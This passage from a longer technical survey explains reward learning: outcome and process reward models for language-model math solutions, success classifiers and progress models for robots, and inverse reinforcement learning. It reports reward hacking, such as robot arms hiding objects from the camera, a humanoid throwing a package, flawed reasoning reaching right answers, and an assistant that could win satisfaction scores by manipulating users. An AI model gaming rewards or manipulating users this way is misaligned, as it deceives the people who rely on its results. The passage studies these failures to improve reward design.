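| Fit with memory, one solution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even with the memory, more than one reward function fits the same verdicts. For example, one that gives a reward of 1 for the key and subtracts 1 if the robot then turns away also fits them.

One of Early and colleagues' five simulated tasks resembles the cupboard, since a treasure is worth nothing until the robot has collected a key. The model without memory predicted the totals with a squared error of 7.76. The best all-round model, which had memory, reduced this to 0.39 and reduced the error in the step rewards from 0.011 to 0.001. Another model with memory predicted the totals slightly better, at 0.36, but its step rewards were almost as bad as those of the model without memory. It had learned only to predict totals, and the researchers worked out its step rewards afterwards from changes in its predictions.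 Part of its error may come from defining step rewards differently, because this calculation can credit the robot when it collects the key, while the true reward comes only at the treasure.

A program generated all of the labels from the exact total, so the tests don't show how well the method handles people's verdicts. Swapping labels between attempts made the predictions worse, but in nearly every test the best model still did better than the memoryless model with perfect labels until at least 30% of its labels were swapped.

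### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning, and a program can check the final answer. Researchers train two kinds of model to score these solutions. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished answer, and a *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. Either can pick the best of many attempts or supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

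In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) were the first to compare the two kinds of feedback thoroughly. They used a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. To train the outcome model, they labeled every step of a solution according to whether the solution's final answer was correct, much as Buro labeled Othello positions with the result of the game.

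For the process model, annotators compared each of 1,560 solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. Researchers still label solutions this way because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it can be unclear what a "correct" step means once the reasoning has gone wrong.

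Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer had at least one wrong step. In each row, the system chose from 96 attempts per problem.

| Training | How the system chose an answer | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
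| Imitating written solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcing solutions the outcome model preferred | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The outcome and process models did about equally well. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is far smaller than the disagreement among raters, since the first figure would be 8.3% if one rater's objection were enough and 0.6% if both had to object. The process model also had few labels and started from the outcome model's weights, so it had little chance to become very different from the outcome model.

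The outcome model agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. This would also explain why training on the outcome model's choices led to far fewer bad steps than training directly on right answers. One solution from the directly trained model reached the right answer after claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers caution that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. By contrast, an assistant could get excellent satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

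The following year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process models clearly outperformed outcome models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their annotators gave 800,000 labels to the steps of about 75,000 solutions. When each model chose among 1,860 attempts per problem, the process model picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, against 72% for the outcome model and 70% for majority voting. The two models had learned from different solutions, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model trained on the same solutions, with labels from the large process model instead of annotators. The models trained on step labels again did better. The result probably differs from the one on GSM8K because solutions to school problems have few steps, which makes it easier to infer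 from a single verdict which steps were right.

### Step labels from final answers alone

Few research groups could afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a second language model, the *completer*. The completer finishes a partial solution several times, and a program checks each final answer. The share of correct answers becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution.

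Suppose 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer after the second step of a solution, but only 1 of 8 does after the third. This drop makes the third step suspect. A smaller drop, such as from 6 to 4, would be weak evidence of a mistake because it could easily happen by chance even if both steps were equally good.

Wang and colleagues also tried a "hard" label, which counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds. Under this rule the second and third steps both pass. On 160 hand-labelled steps, the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and, as expected, less often with more, because each extra continuation gives a bad step another chance to pass. If a bad step leaves a 10% chance of recovery, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four tries and 57% of the time with eight. The share of continuations that reached the right answer moved closer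 to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. But process models trained on either kind of label worked about equally well, and Wang and colleagues used the hard labels, with eight continuations, because they were easier to train on.

In one exam question, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18 and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One attempt had 90 + 15*d* for the first sum instead of 108 + 15*d*, where *d* is the difference between consecutive terms. The process model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 at this step. The outcome model gave the whole attempt 0.84, more than the 0.73 it gave a solution with the right answer.

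The process model chose a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems when selecting from 256 attempts per problem by a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, it beat the outcome model by only 1.4 points. Reinforcement learning with rewards for each step raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an outcome model raised it to 31.3%. But the process model was worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved model's attempts (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues think the process model was no longer good enough to judge the stronger model.

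The labels measure the completer's chance of success, not whether a step is valid. A wrong step may get a good label because a strong completer repairs the mistake, and a valid step may get a bad label because a weak completer fails to finish a correct but difficult argument. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on different kinds of labels using ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. Models trained on continuation labels did worst, although they had the most data. Models trained on a language model's judgements of the steps did better, and those trained on human labels did best, although they had the least data. *SCAN* (2025) treats the noise in continuation labels as a problem to correct during training.

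Checking validity directly requires different rules. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a language model splits a proof into minimal deductions and leaves each one "open" until everything it uses has a proof or a precise source. The model may call a step flawed only if it can show the flaw, and it may not pass a step by substituting a different argument, as a completer does whenever it reaches the right answer by its own route.

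### Step scores without continuations

Finishing every partial solution eight times takes a lot of computing, and several methods avoid it. *FreePRM* (2025) marks all the steps of a solution correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. Its model can also assign some probability to a third option, neither correct nor incorrect, which absorbs part of the error in these labels. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains an outcome model, whose score for a partial solution estimates the chance of a right answer. It then labels the first step where this score drops sharply as the mistake. This is close to RUDDER's method, with a threshold added.

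*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores from the way it writes the outcome score. It compares the probability that a model in training, $\pi_\theta$, assigns to a solution $y$ with the probability that a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, assigns to it. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over steps:

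$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\beta$ scales the scores. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives three steps probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while the trained model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The step scores are 0.69, 0 and −1.10. They add up to −0.41, which the logistic function converts to a 40% chance that the answer is right. Training fits only this final probability to the checked answers, and the step scores are a by-product.

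The step scores up to a given step add up to a prediction of how highly the model would score the reference model's continuations from there, using a kind of average that gives extra weight to the best ones. Each step's score is therefore also the change in that prediction. In the experiments, adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement. Those labels also come from final answers, so they may have contained little that the model hadn't already learned, and human step labels might still help.

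### Is one verdict enough?

The gap between outcome and process models could have two causes. A single verdict may contain too little information, or the training methods may waste what it contains. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied the direct fit, in which step rewards have to add up to the totals, and proved a limit on its error. For any policy $\pi$, the expected return $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ under the fitted reward differs from the true one, $J(\pi)$, by at most a constant times

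$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $n$ is the number of attempts in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. The *coverage* $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the data include that action there. If the policy takes an action in a state where the data never include it, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

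Coverage of single steps is much easier to get than coverage of whole attempts. Suppose an attempt consists of 30 choices between two options, the state records only how many choices have been made, and the choices in the data are random. Each option appears half the time at each step, so $C$ is at most 2, but a particular sequence of 30 choices appears only about once in a billion attempts.

Errors in the step rewards can cancel in the sum for one attempt, as with rewards of 5 for the key and −5 for the walk. But the robot also walks down the corridor without the key, and in those attempts nothing cancels the −5. The proof generalises this argument by showing that if attempts in the data often reach the same state in different ways, large errors before and after that state can't cancel every time.

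Learning from step rewards needs the same coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. But for a fixed error, the limit requires a number of attempts proportional to $H^3$, so ten times as many steps could mean a thousand times as many attempts. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the verdict is the sum of the attempt's step rewards, plus at most some well-behaved noise.

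The result is of limited help for language models, because the state is usually the entire text so far. Two different solutions therefore never arrive at the same state, and covering every state means covering every solution. Learning from totals is still no harder than learning from step rewards in this sense, but neither comes with a useful guarantee. The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when a program has to collect its own data as it learns, some problems require exponentially more attempts with totals than with step rewards.

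Jia and colleagues also examined which quantity to use as a step reward. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a familiar method that works 80% of the time or by a difficult one that it could learn to carry out perfectly. Each method takes three steps, and the completer's success rates after each step are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for the familiar method, and 0.2, 0.2 and 1 for the difficult one. Adding up these rates gives 2.4 for the familiar method and 1.4 for the difficult one, so the model would learn the worse method. Adding up the *changes* in the rate, starting from 0, gives 0.8 and 1, which ranks them correctly. Jia and colleagues proved the general version: the advantage function of any policy works as a step reward, while its expected returns can lead to the wrong policy. The common practice of rewarding a model for each step's chance of success can therefore teach it the wrong method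 even if the estimates are perfect.

### Checked answers in current practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how automatic checks of final answers became central to training reasoning models between 2024 and 2026, in systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek's method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and every token in an answer gets the same credit, whichever step it belongs to. That credit is the answer's score minus the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 2 of 8 are right, the average is 0.25, so each token in a right answer gets 0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO then rescales these numbers. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models, which score individual steps, among the approaches that didn't work well enough to justify the extra computation.

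Equal credit can still distinguish between steps if several answers begin the same way. Suppose three of the eight answers share their first step and two of those three are right. The step then gets a total of 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, which reflects how often it led to success. *GRPO is secretly a process reward model* (2025), which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites, makes this connection.

Learned step scores now mostly supplement these checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as a source of partial credit when right answers are rare. In PRIME, one of its examples, the step scores come from a probability ratio like the one above, and the reward model keeps training on newly checked answers as the policy changes. This addresses the problem Wang and colleagues had with a process model that fell behind the policy. Other scorers write out an analysis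 before giving a verdict. *StepWiser* (2025) trains such a judge on step labels derived from checked final answers, and the verifier in *STRIDE* (2026) turns the result into a written comment on every step.

The problem is harder for agents, which may take hundreds of actions, such as searching files and running programs, before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. *ProCAP* (2026) is one of many recent attempts to divide the credit for such long runs. The work it cites includes rewards for reaching milestones, written criteria for judging each action, and language models that estimate the value of the agent's situation.

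## What can robots learn from success and failure labels?

It is hard to write a program that checks whether a robot has draped a cloth neatly over a box. A person can tell by looking, but it would be tedious to judge all of the tens of thousands of camera images that a robot produces while it learns. The simplest solution is to label some images by whether they show the task finished, train a classifier on them and use its output as the reward.

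*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a common form of this reward. The reward is $\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the classifier's probability that image $s$ shows the finished task. It is −4.6 at a probability of 1%, −0.7 at 50% and almost 0 at 99%. The probability often rises gradually as the robot nears the goal, so the reward can guide a robot that has not yet succeeded.

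### Images that fool the classifier

A classifier that is accurate on its training images may be badly wrong about images unlike them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it steers the robot towards whatever scores highest, even when the score is a mistake. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports examples with learned rewards for simulated robot arms. One arm dropped the object it was lifting but still got a high reward, because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view. Another was supposed to stack two blocks but instead hid all the objects from the camera.

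Collecting more failure images beforehand would keep the robot from exploiting the classifier's errors only if the images covered everything the robot might try. VICE, introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), collects failure examples during training, so the user supplies only examples of success. The robot runs its current policy, the classifier learns to tell the resulting states from the user's examples, and the policy then trains on the updated reward. Any state that the classifier mislabels as a success becomes an example of failure in the next round.

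In one simulation, a four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal. It ended 0.64 metres away on average with VICE, compared with 2.71 metres with a fixed classifier trained to distinguish successful states from those of a randomly moving robot. With a true signal of whether it had reached the goal, it ended 1.61 metres away, probably because the signal gave no guidance until the robot got there by luck. But VICE needed 500 examples of success for this task, and 10,000 for an arm that learned to push an object using camera images.

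Singh and colleagues reduced the number of success examples needed by also having the user label images while the robot practiced. At fixed intervals, the user sees the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question and says whether the task is finished. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of worked less well, because the robot exploits the classifier's confident mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with 80 success images per task, 25 to 75 questions and between 90 minutes and 4 hours of practice.

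| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 10 trials. In simulation, runs with only VICE or only questions sometimes learned a task and sometimes failed, while the combined method was more consistent. The differences between the VICE-only and questions-only columns may therefore be due to chance. The shelf had more than one free slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest, which it could not have learned from a single picture of the goal.

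### When the robot starts to succeed

VICE treats every state the robot reaches as a failure, even when the robot has finished the task. This may do little harm, because if finished tasks are equally common among the user's examples and the robot's states, the best classifier gives them a 50% probability of success and gives unfinished ones close to 0. But a large neural network may learn to separate the two sets by an irrelevant difference, such as the lighting, so that even a perfect attempt gets a low reward.

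Xu and Denil therefore treat the robot's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in it, and let each $L$ be the average penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, that a classifier would incur if the right answer were "failure". Then

$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{robot}} - \eta\, L_{\text{successes}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives successes 80% and failures 20%, and half of the robot's states are successes. The penalties are 1.61 for successes and 0.22 for failures, which average 0.92 over the robot's states. Subtracting half of 1.61 leaves the failures' contribution of 0.11, which is half of 0.22. This calculation works without labels for the robot's states, provided that the robot's successes look like the user's examples.

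In a simulated lifting task, Xu and Denil compared this with a standard imitation method, whose classifier treats all of the robot's behaviour as negative. As training went on, the standard classifier recognised fewer of the successful demonstrations that it hadn't trained on, while the new one kept recognising them all. However, someone has to choose $\eta$. The classifier labels everything a failure if $\eta$ is too low and a success if it is too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout. No fixed value can be right for the whole of training, because the share of successes rises as the robot improves.

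The same formula also helped with the hidden objects. Xu and Denil trained a second classifier to recognise states like those the reward model had learned from, and set the reward to zero in all other states, so the stacking arm received no reward for blocking the camera.

### Drawing progress over a video

Success labels don't distinguish an attempt that almost worked from one that made no progress. In *reward sketching*, a DeepMind method, a person moves through a video of an attempt and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to finishing. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports that one person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

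Annotators who sketched reward curves for videos agreed on which moments in a video were better, but they drew the curves on different scales. The reward network therefore learns mainly from the order of frames within a video. If two sketched values differ by more than 0.2, the predicted rewards should differ by at least 0.1 in the same direction, and the loss is any shortfall. For example, if the sketched values are 0.3 and 0.6 and the predictions are 0.50 and 0.55, the order is right but the gap is 0.05 too small, so the loss is 0.05. A second loss pushes the predicted reward above 0.9 for frames in which the task is finished and below 0.7 for frames in which it is not.

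The learned reward can also score old recordings from other tasks. Cabi and colleagues used rewards learned from 894 sketched videos of lifting and 1,201 of stacking to score about 38,000 recorded attempts, then trained policies entirely on these recordings. In sets of 10 trials, the robot lifted familiar objects 8 times and new ones 5 times, and stacked familiar objects 6 times and new ones 4 times. Policies trained only on recordings of the task itself almost always failed, so reusing the other data accounted for much of the benefit.

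Early reward functions had mistakes that the robot exploited, so annotators had to sketch rewards for the videos in which this happened. They usually repeated the cycle two or three times per task. Cabi and colleagues warn that sketching would be hard for repetitive movements, such as walking, and for tasks where speed matters.

### Learning to fold laundry from one label per attempt

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, estimates a similar progress curve from a single label. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, use it to train a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and a fixed rule turns this label into rewards:

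$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The return from any point in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps still to go, and in a failed one it is a large negative number. A value network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. The program then estimates the advantage of an action by checking how the prediction changes over the next few steps:

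$$A = \text{rewards over the next } N \text{ steps} + V(\text{later}) - V(\text{now})$$

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt. If it predicts 80 after another 10 steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is 10 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 10 steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −40. As in RUDDER, changes in the prediction distribute credit for a single success or failure label across many steps.

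The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. An action counts as positive if its advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake, and these corrections always count as positive. After training, the robot always runs with "Advantage: positive" in its input.

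Before practising, the policy had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then from demonstrations of the particular task. The table shows what practice added.

| Task | What counted as success | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | About 50% more successes per hour |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
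| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds without a serious mistake | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Cardboard boxes | Assembled and stacked within 600 seconds | About twice as many successes per hour |
| One T-shirt, laid out so that the starting policy often failed | Folded with the collar facing up within 200 seconds | 97% success |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Box assembly took more data than folding T-shirts, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each of two rounds. Successes per hour fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Most remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

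The T-shirt experiments are the best evidence that the labels themselves help, because the robot practised without corrections. It made only 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts. How the policy uses the values also matters. Amin and colleagues used two established methods to train policies on the same data, and those policies completed far fewer folds per hour.

RECAP's value network predicts how an attempt will go, but a person still labels each new attempt and resets the scene. The gains are also on tasks the robot had practised, so they don't show how useful the labels would be for a new task.

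### One reward model for many robots

A reward model that worked for any task would remove the need for new labels. Most recent attempts start from a vision-language model, already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it to judge robot videos. Many of these models predict progress as well as success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end doesn't show whether the robot is advancing, standing still or undoing its earlier work.

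Failed attempts are the scarcest data, since people mostly record robots doing things right. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows complete success for that instruction, partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot". They also cut videos short before the task was finished. Together with the original successes and some real attempts graded by people, these made 45,072 training examples, each graded from 1 to 5.

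On 2,831 test videos with human-checked grades, the larger RoboReward model was wrong by 0.67 of a grade on average. The model it started from was wrong by 0.89, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025, by 0.69. Most of the test videos were also altered successes, which probably favours a model trained on such videos. On the real attempts alone, training reduced the error only from 0.85 to 0.77.

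Lee and colleagues then used the model's grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's success labels | 75% | 90% |

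RoboReward was clearly useful on both new tasks. Labels from a person led to higher success rates than RoboReward's did, but there were so few trials that the differences could be due to chance. The model is much less accurate for some robots than for others. On videos from one two-armed robot, its average error was 1.39 grades, enough to confuse a near success with a half-finished task.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use far more data, with over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and some from people. They assume that a successful demonstration progresses evenly, so the target halfway through is 0.5. They can't assume this of a failed attempt, in which the robot may get close and then drop the object. Their model therefore learns from failures by predicting which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. The pairs need no new human judgements.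 They can be a success and a failure, videos of different tasks, or a video and a partly rewound version of itself, which looks like a robot undoing its work.

Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The recordings covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six kinds were absent from the training data.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ for ranking attempts by quality |
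|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column hardly changes, while the second doubles. So a model can follow a successful video almost perfectly and still be poor at telling success from failure. A robot needs that second ability far more while it is learning. RoboReward's smaller model reached a τ of 0.50 on the same test.

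A real robot arm trained with rewards from Robometer improved its success rate from 20% to 85% on one task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, it reached 55% on the first task and 20% on the second. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues designed it to grade whole attempts, and here it was also used to guide the robot during them.

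Robometer's scores also helped train a type of robot that was not in its data. But its accuracy varies by task. In a test on 100 new attempts, its F1 score for detecting failures was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel. These models therefore give usable scores for many tasks, robots and camera views related to those in their data, including some new ones, but their scores for a new task still need checking before a robot trains on them. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) adds more detailed labels and trains a model to predict the type of failure, the actions associated with it and the state of any recovery.

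### Success by throwing the package

A success label usually doesn't record how the robot completed the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. They first used Eureka, a system in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it using figures such as the success rate. The humanoid learned to throw the package at the target, which counted as success. When a vision-language model watched videos of the attempts and revised the reward for each part of the instruction, the humanoid pushed the package as intended. The two systems had similar success rates on four such tasks, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

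RoboReward's grades have the same gap because they depend only on whether the final state meets the requirements. A thrown package that landed in the right place should get a 5. Robometer takes the whole attempt as input, but most of its labels concern progress and completion, so the labels provide little evidence of whether people would prefer a slower, gentler success.

People can put some preferences into the label by defining success more strictly, as Amin and colleagues did with the collar. Their reward rule also includes preferences that don't come from the labels. The −1 per step favors faster folding, and the size of $C_{\text{fail}}$ sets how much extra time is worth taking to avoid a failure. An owner who prefers a slow robot that never creases a shirt would have to change the rule, redefine success, or express that preference through separate comparisons of speed and care, like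 those Torne and colleagues collected.

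## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations. A demonstration records how a person did the task, so it shows whether they threw a package or pushed it, which a success label doesn't. Copying the recorded movements stops working when the situation changes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where the traffic is different every time. They knew how to drive but doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well.

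### When is the expert's behaviour optimal?

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic condition in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began with an expert whose whole policy $\pi$ is known, and asked which reward functions would make it optimal. The answer is every reward function under which the expert's action is at least as good as any other, in every state:

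$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once and then going back to the expert's policy. It is enough to check single departures like this, because if none of them helps, no combination of them does either. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same on both sides and cancels. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, this leaves a comparison of the values of the states that come next:

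$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

$P$ gives the probability of reaching each next state. The values are sums of discounted rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard software can solve thousands of these inequalities.

Take the robot's room again, with an owner who demonstrates the wall route. Let arriving at the dock be worth $d$, stepping onto the rug cost $x$, and every other move count for nothing. The wall route returns $0.81d$, the rug route $0.9d - x$ and staying at the door 0. (The owner never stood on the rug, so this assumes that someone who did would walk on to the dock.) The conditions at the door are

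$$0.81d \ge 0.9d - x \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.81d \ge 0$$

so the rug must cost at least $0.09d$, and $d$ can't be negative. The true rewards, $d = 10$ and $x = 4$, pass. So do 10 and 1, or 10 and 1,000. So do 0 and 0, because when nothing earns any reward, no action is worse than any other and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*, and some of it remains however many demonstrations the expert gives. An IRL method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that pass.

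### Choosing the largest margin

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions that separate the expert's policy from the others as clearly as possible. One version, which Mario Martin describes in his course slides, maximises the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A reward of zero everywhere makes this difference zero, so any reward that gives a positive difference is preferred to it. The rewards also need a size limit, since doubling them all would double the difference.

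Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into a practical method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "on the rug" or "in the middle lane". A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, which are the expected discounted counts of how often each feature occurs under the policy. The owner's wall route has feature expectations of 0.81 for the dock and 0 for the rug, and the rug route has 0.9 for the dock and 1 for the rug.

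The program starts with any policy at all. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, with the length of the weight vector limited to 1. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. In the robot's room, starting from a robot that stays at the door, it needs two rounds:

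| Policies found so far | Reward for the dock | Reward for the rug | Expert's margin | Best policy for these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | Rug route |
| Stay, rug route | 0.74 | −0.67 | 0.60 | Wall route |

The robot now behaves like the owner, so no weights can separate the two and the program stops. When the rewards are scaled so that the dock is worth 10, the learned penalty for crossing the rug is 9, but the owner's real penalty is 4. This difference doesn't affect the robot's behavior until the furniture moves. Suppose a new cupboard lengthens the wall route to ten moves, which reduces its return to 3.9. The owner would now cross the rug for a return of 5, but under the learned rewards crossing returns 0, so the robot would still take the wall route.

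Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the program ends up with a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that does nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward. The guarantee holds because two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return for any reward weights. The number of demonstrations it requires depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the accuracy wanted, but not on the number of states, so the guarantee can hold in very large worlds.

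It does depend on having the right features. Without the rug feature, the program's only information about the owner is the figure of 0.81 for the dock. A robot that crosses the rug nine times in ten and otherwise stays at the door would match this exactly, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### Matching the expert's averages

As that robot shows, very different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible, so that it adds no assumptions the data don't support. If each action has a certain result, this leads to the model of noisily rational choice, with a path's return written as $w \cdot f(\tau)$. Here $f(\tau)$ lists the discounted feature counts of path $\tau$, and the weights $w$ have absorbed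 $\beta$. The program looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If $P_w(\tau)$ is the probability that the model gives to path $\tau$, taking the slope of its logarithm gives a simple update:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \Big( \bar f_{\text{expert}} - \sum_{\tau} P_w(\tau)\, f(\tau) \Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the expert's average features, and the second is the average predicted under the current reward. A feature's weight goes up if the expert encounters it more often than predicted.

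With both weights at zero, the three options in the room are equally likely, so the predicted averages are 0.57 for the dock and 0.33 for the rug. The owner's averages are 0.81 and 0. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.24 and −0.33, and the predicted chance of the wall route rises from 33% to 39%.

If the owner always takes the wall route, the updates never stop, because larger weights always bring the prediction closer to 100%. A less consistent owner gives better evidence. Only weights of 5 for the dock and −2 for the rug reproduce the choices of the owner with $\beta = 0.5$ (81% wall, 17% rug, 1% door). These weights are the true rewards multiplied by $\beta$. Their ratio is right this time because the occasional trips across the rug show how much the owner minds it, but this works only if the owner's lapses follow the formula.

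Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model drivers' routes from noisy data, and also used it to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Route choice is still the main success at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of IRL. They also note that economists independently arrived at the same formulas to infer consumers' preferences from their behaviour over time.

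### Comparisons that nobody made

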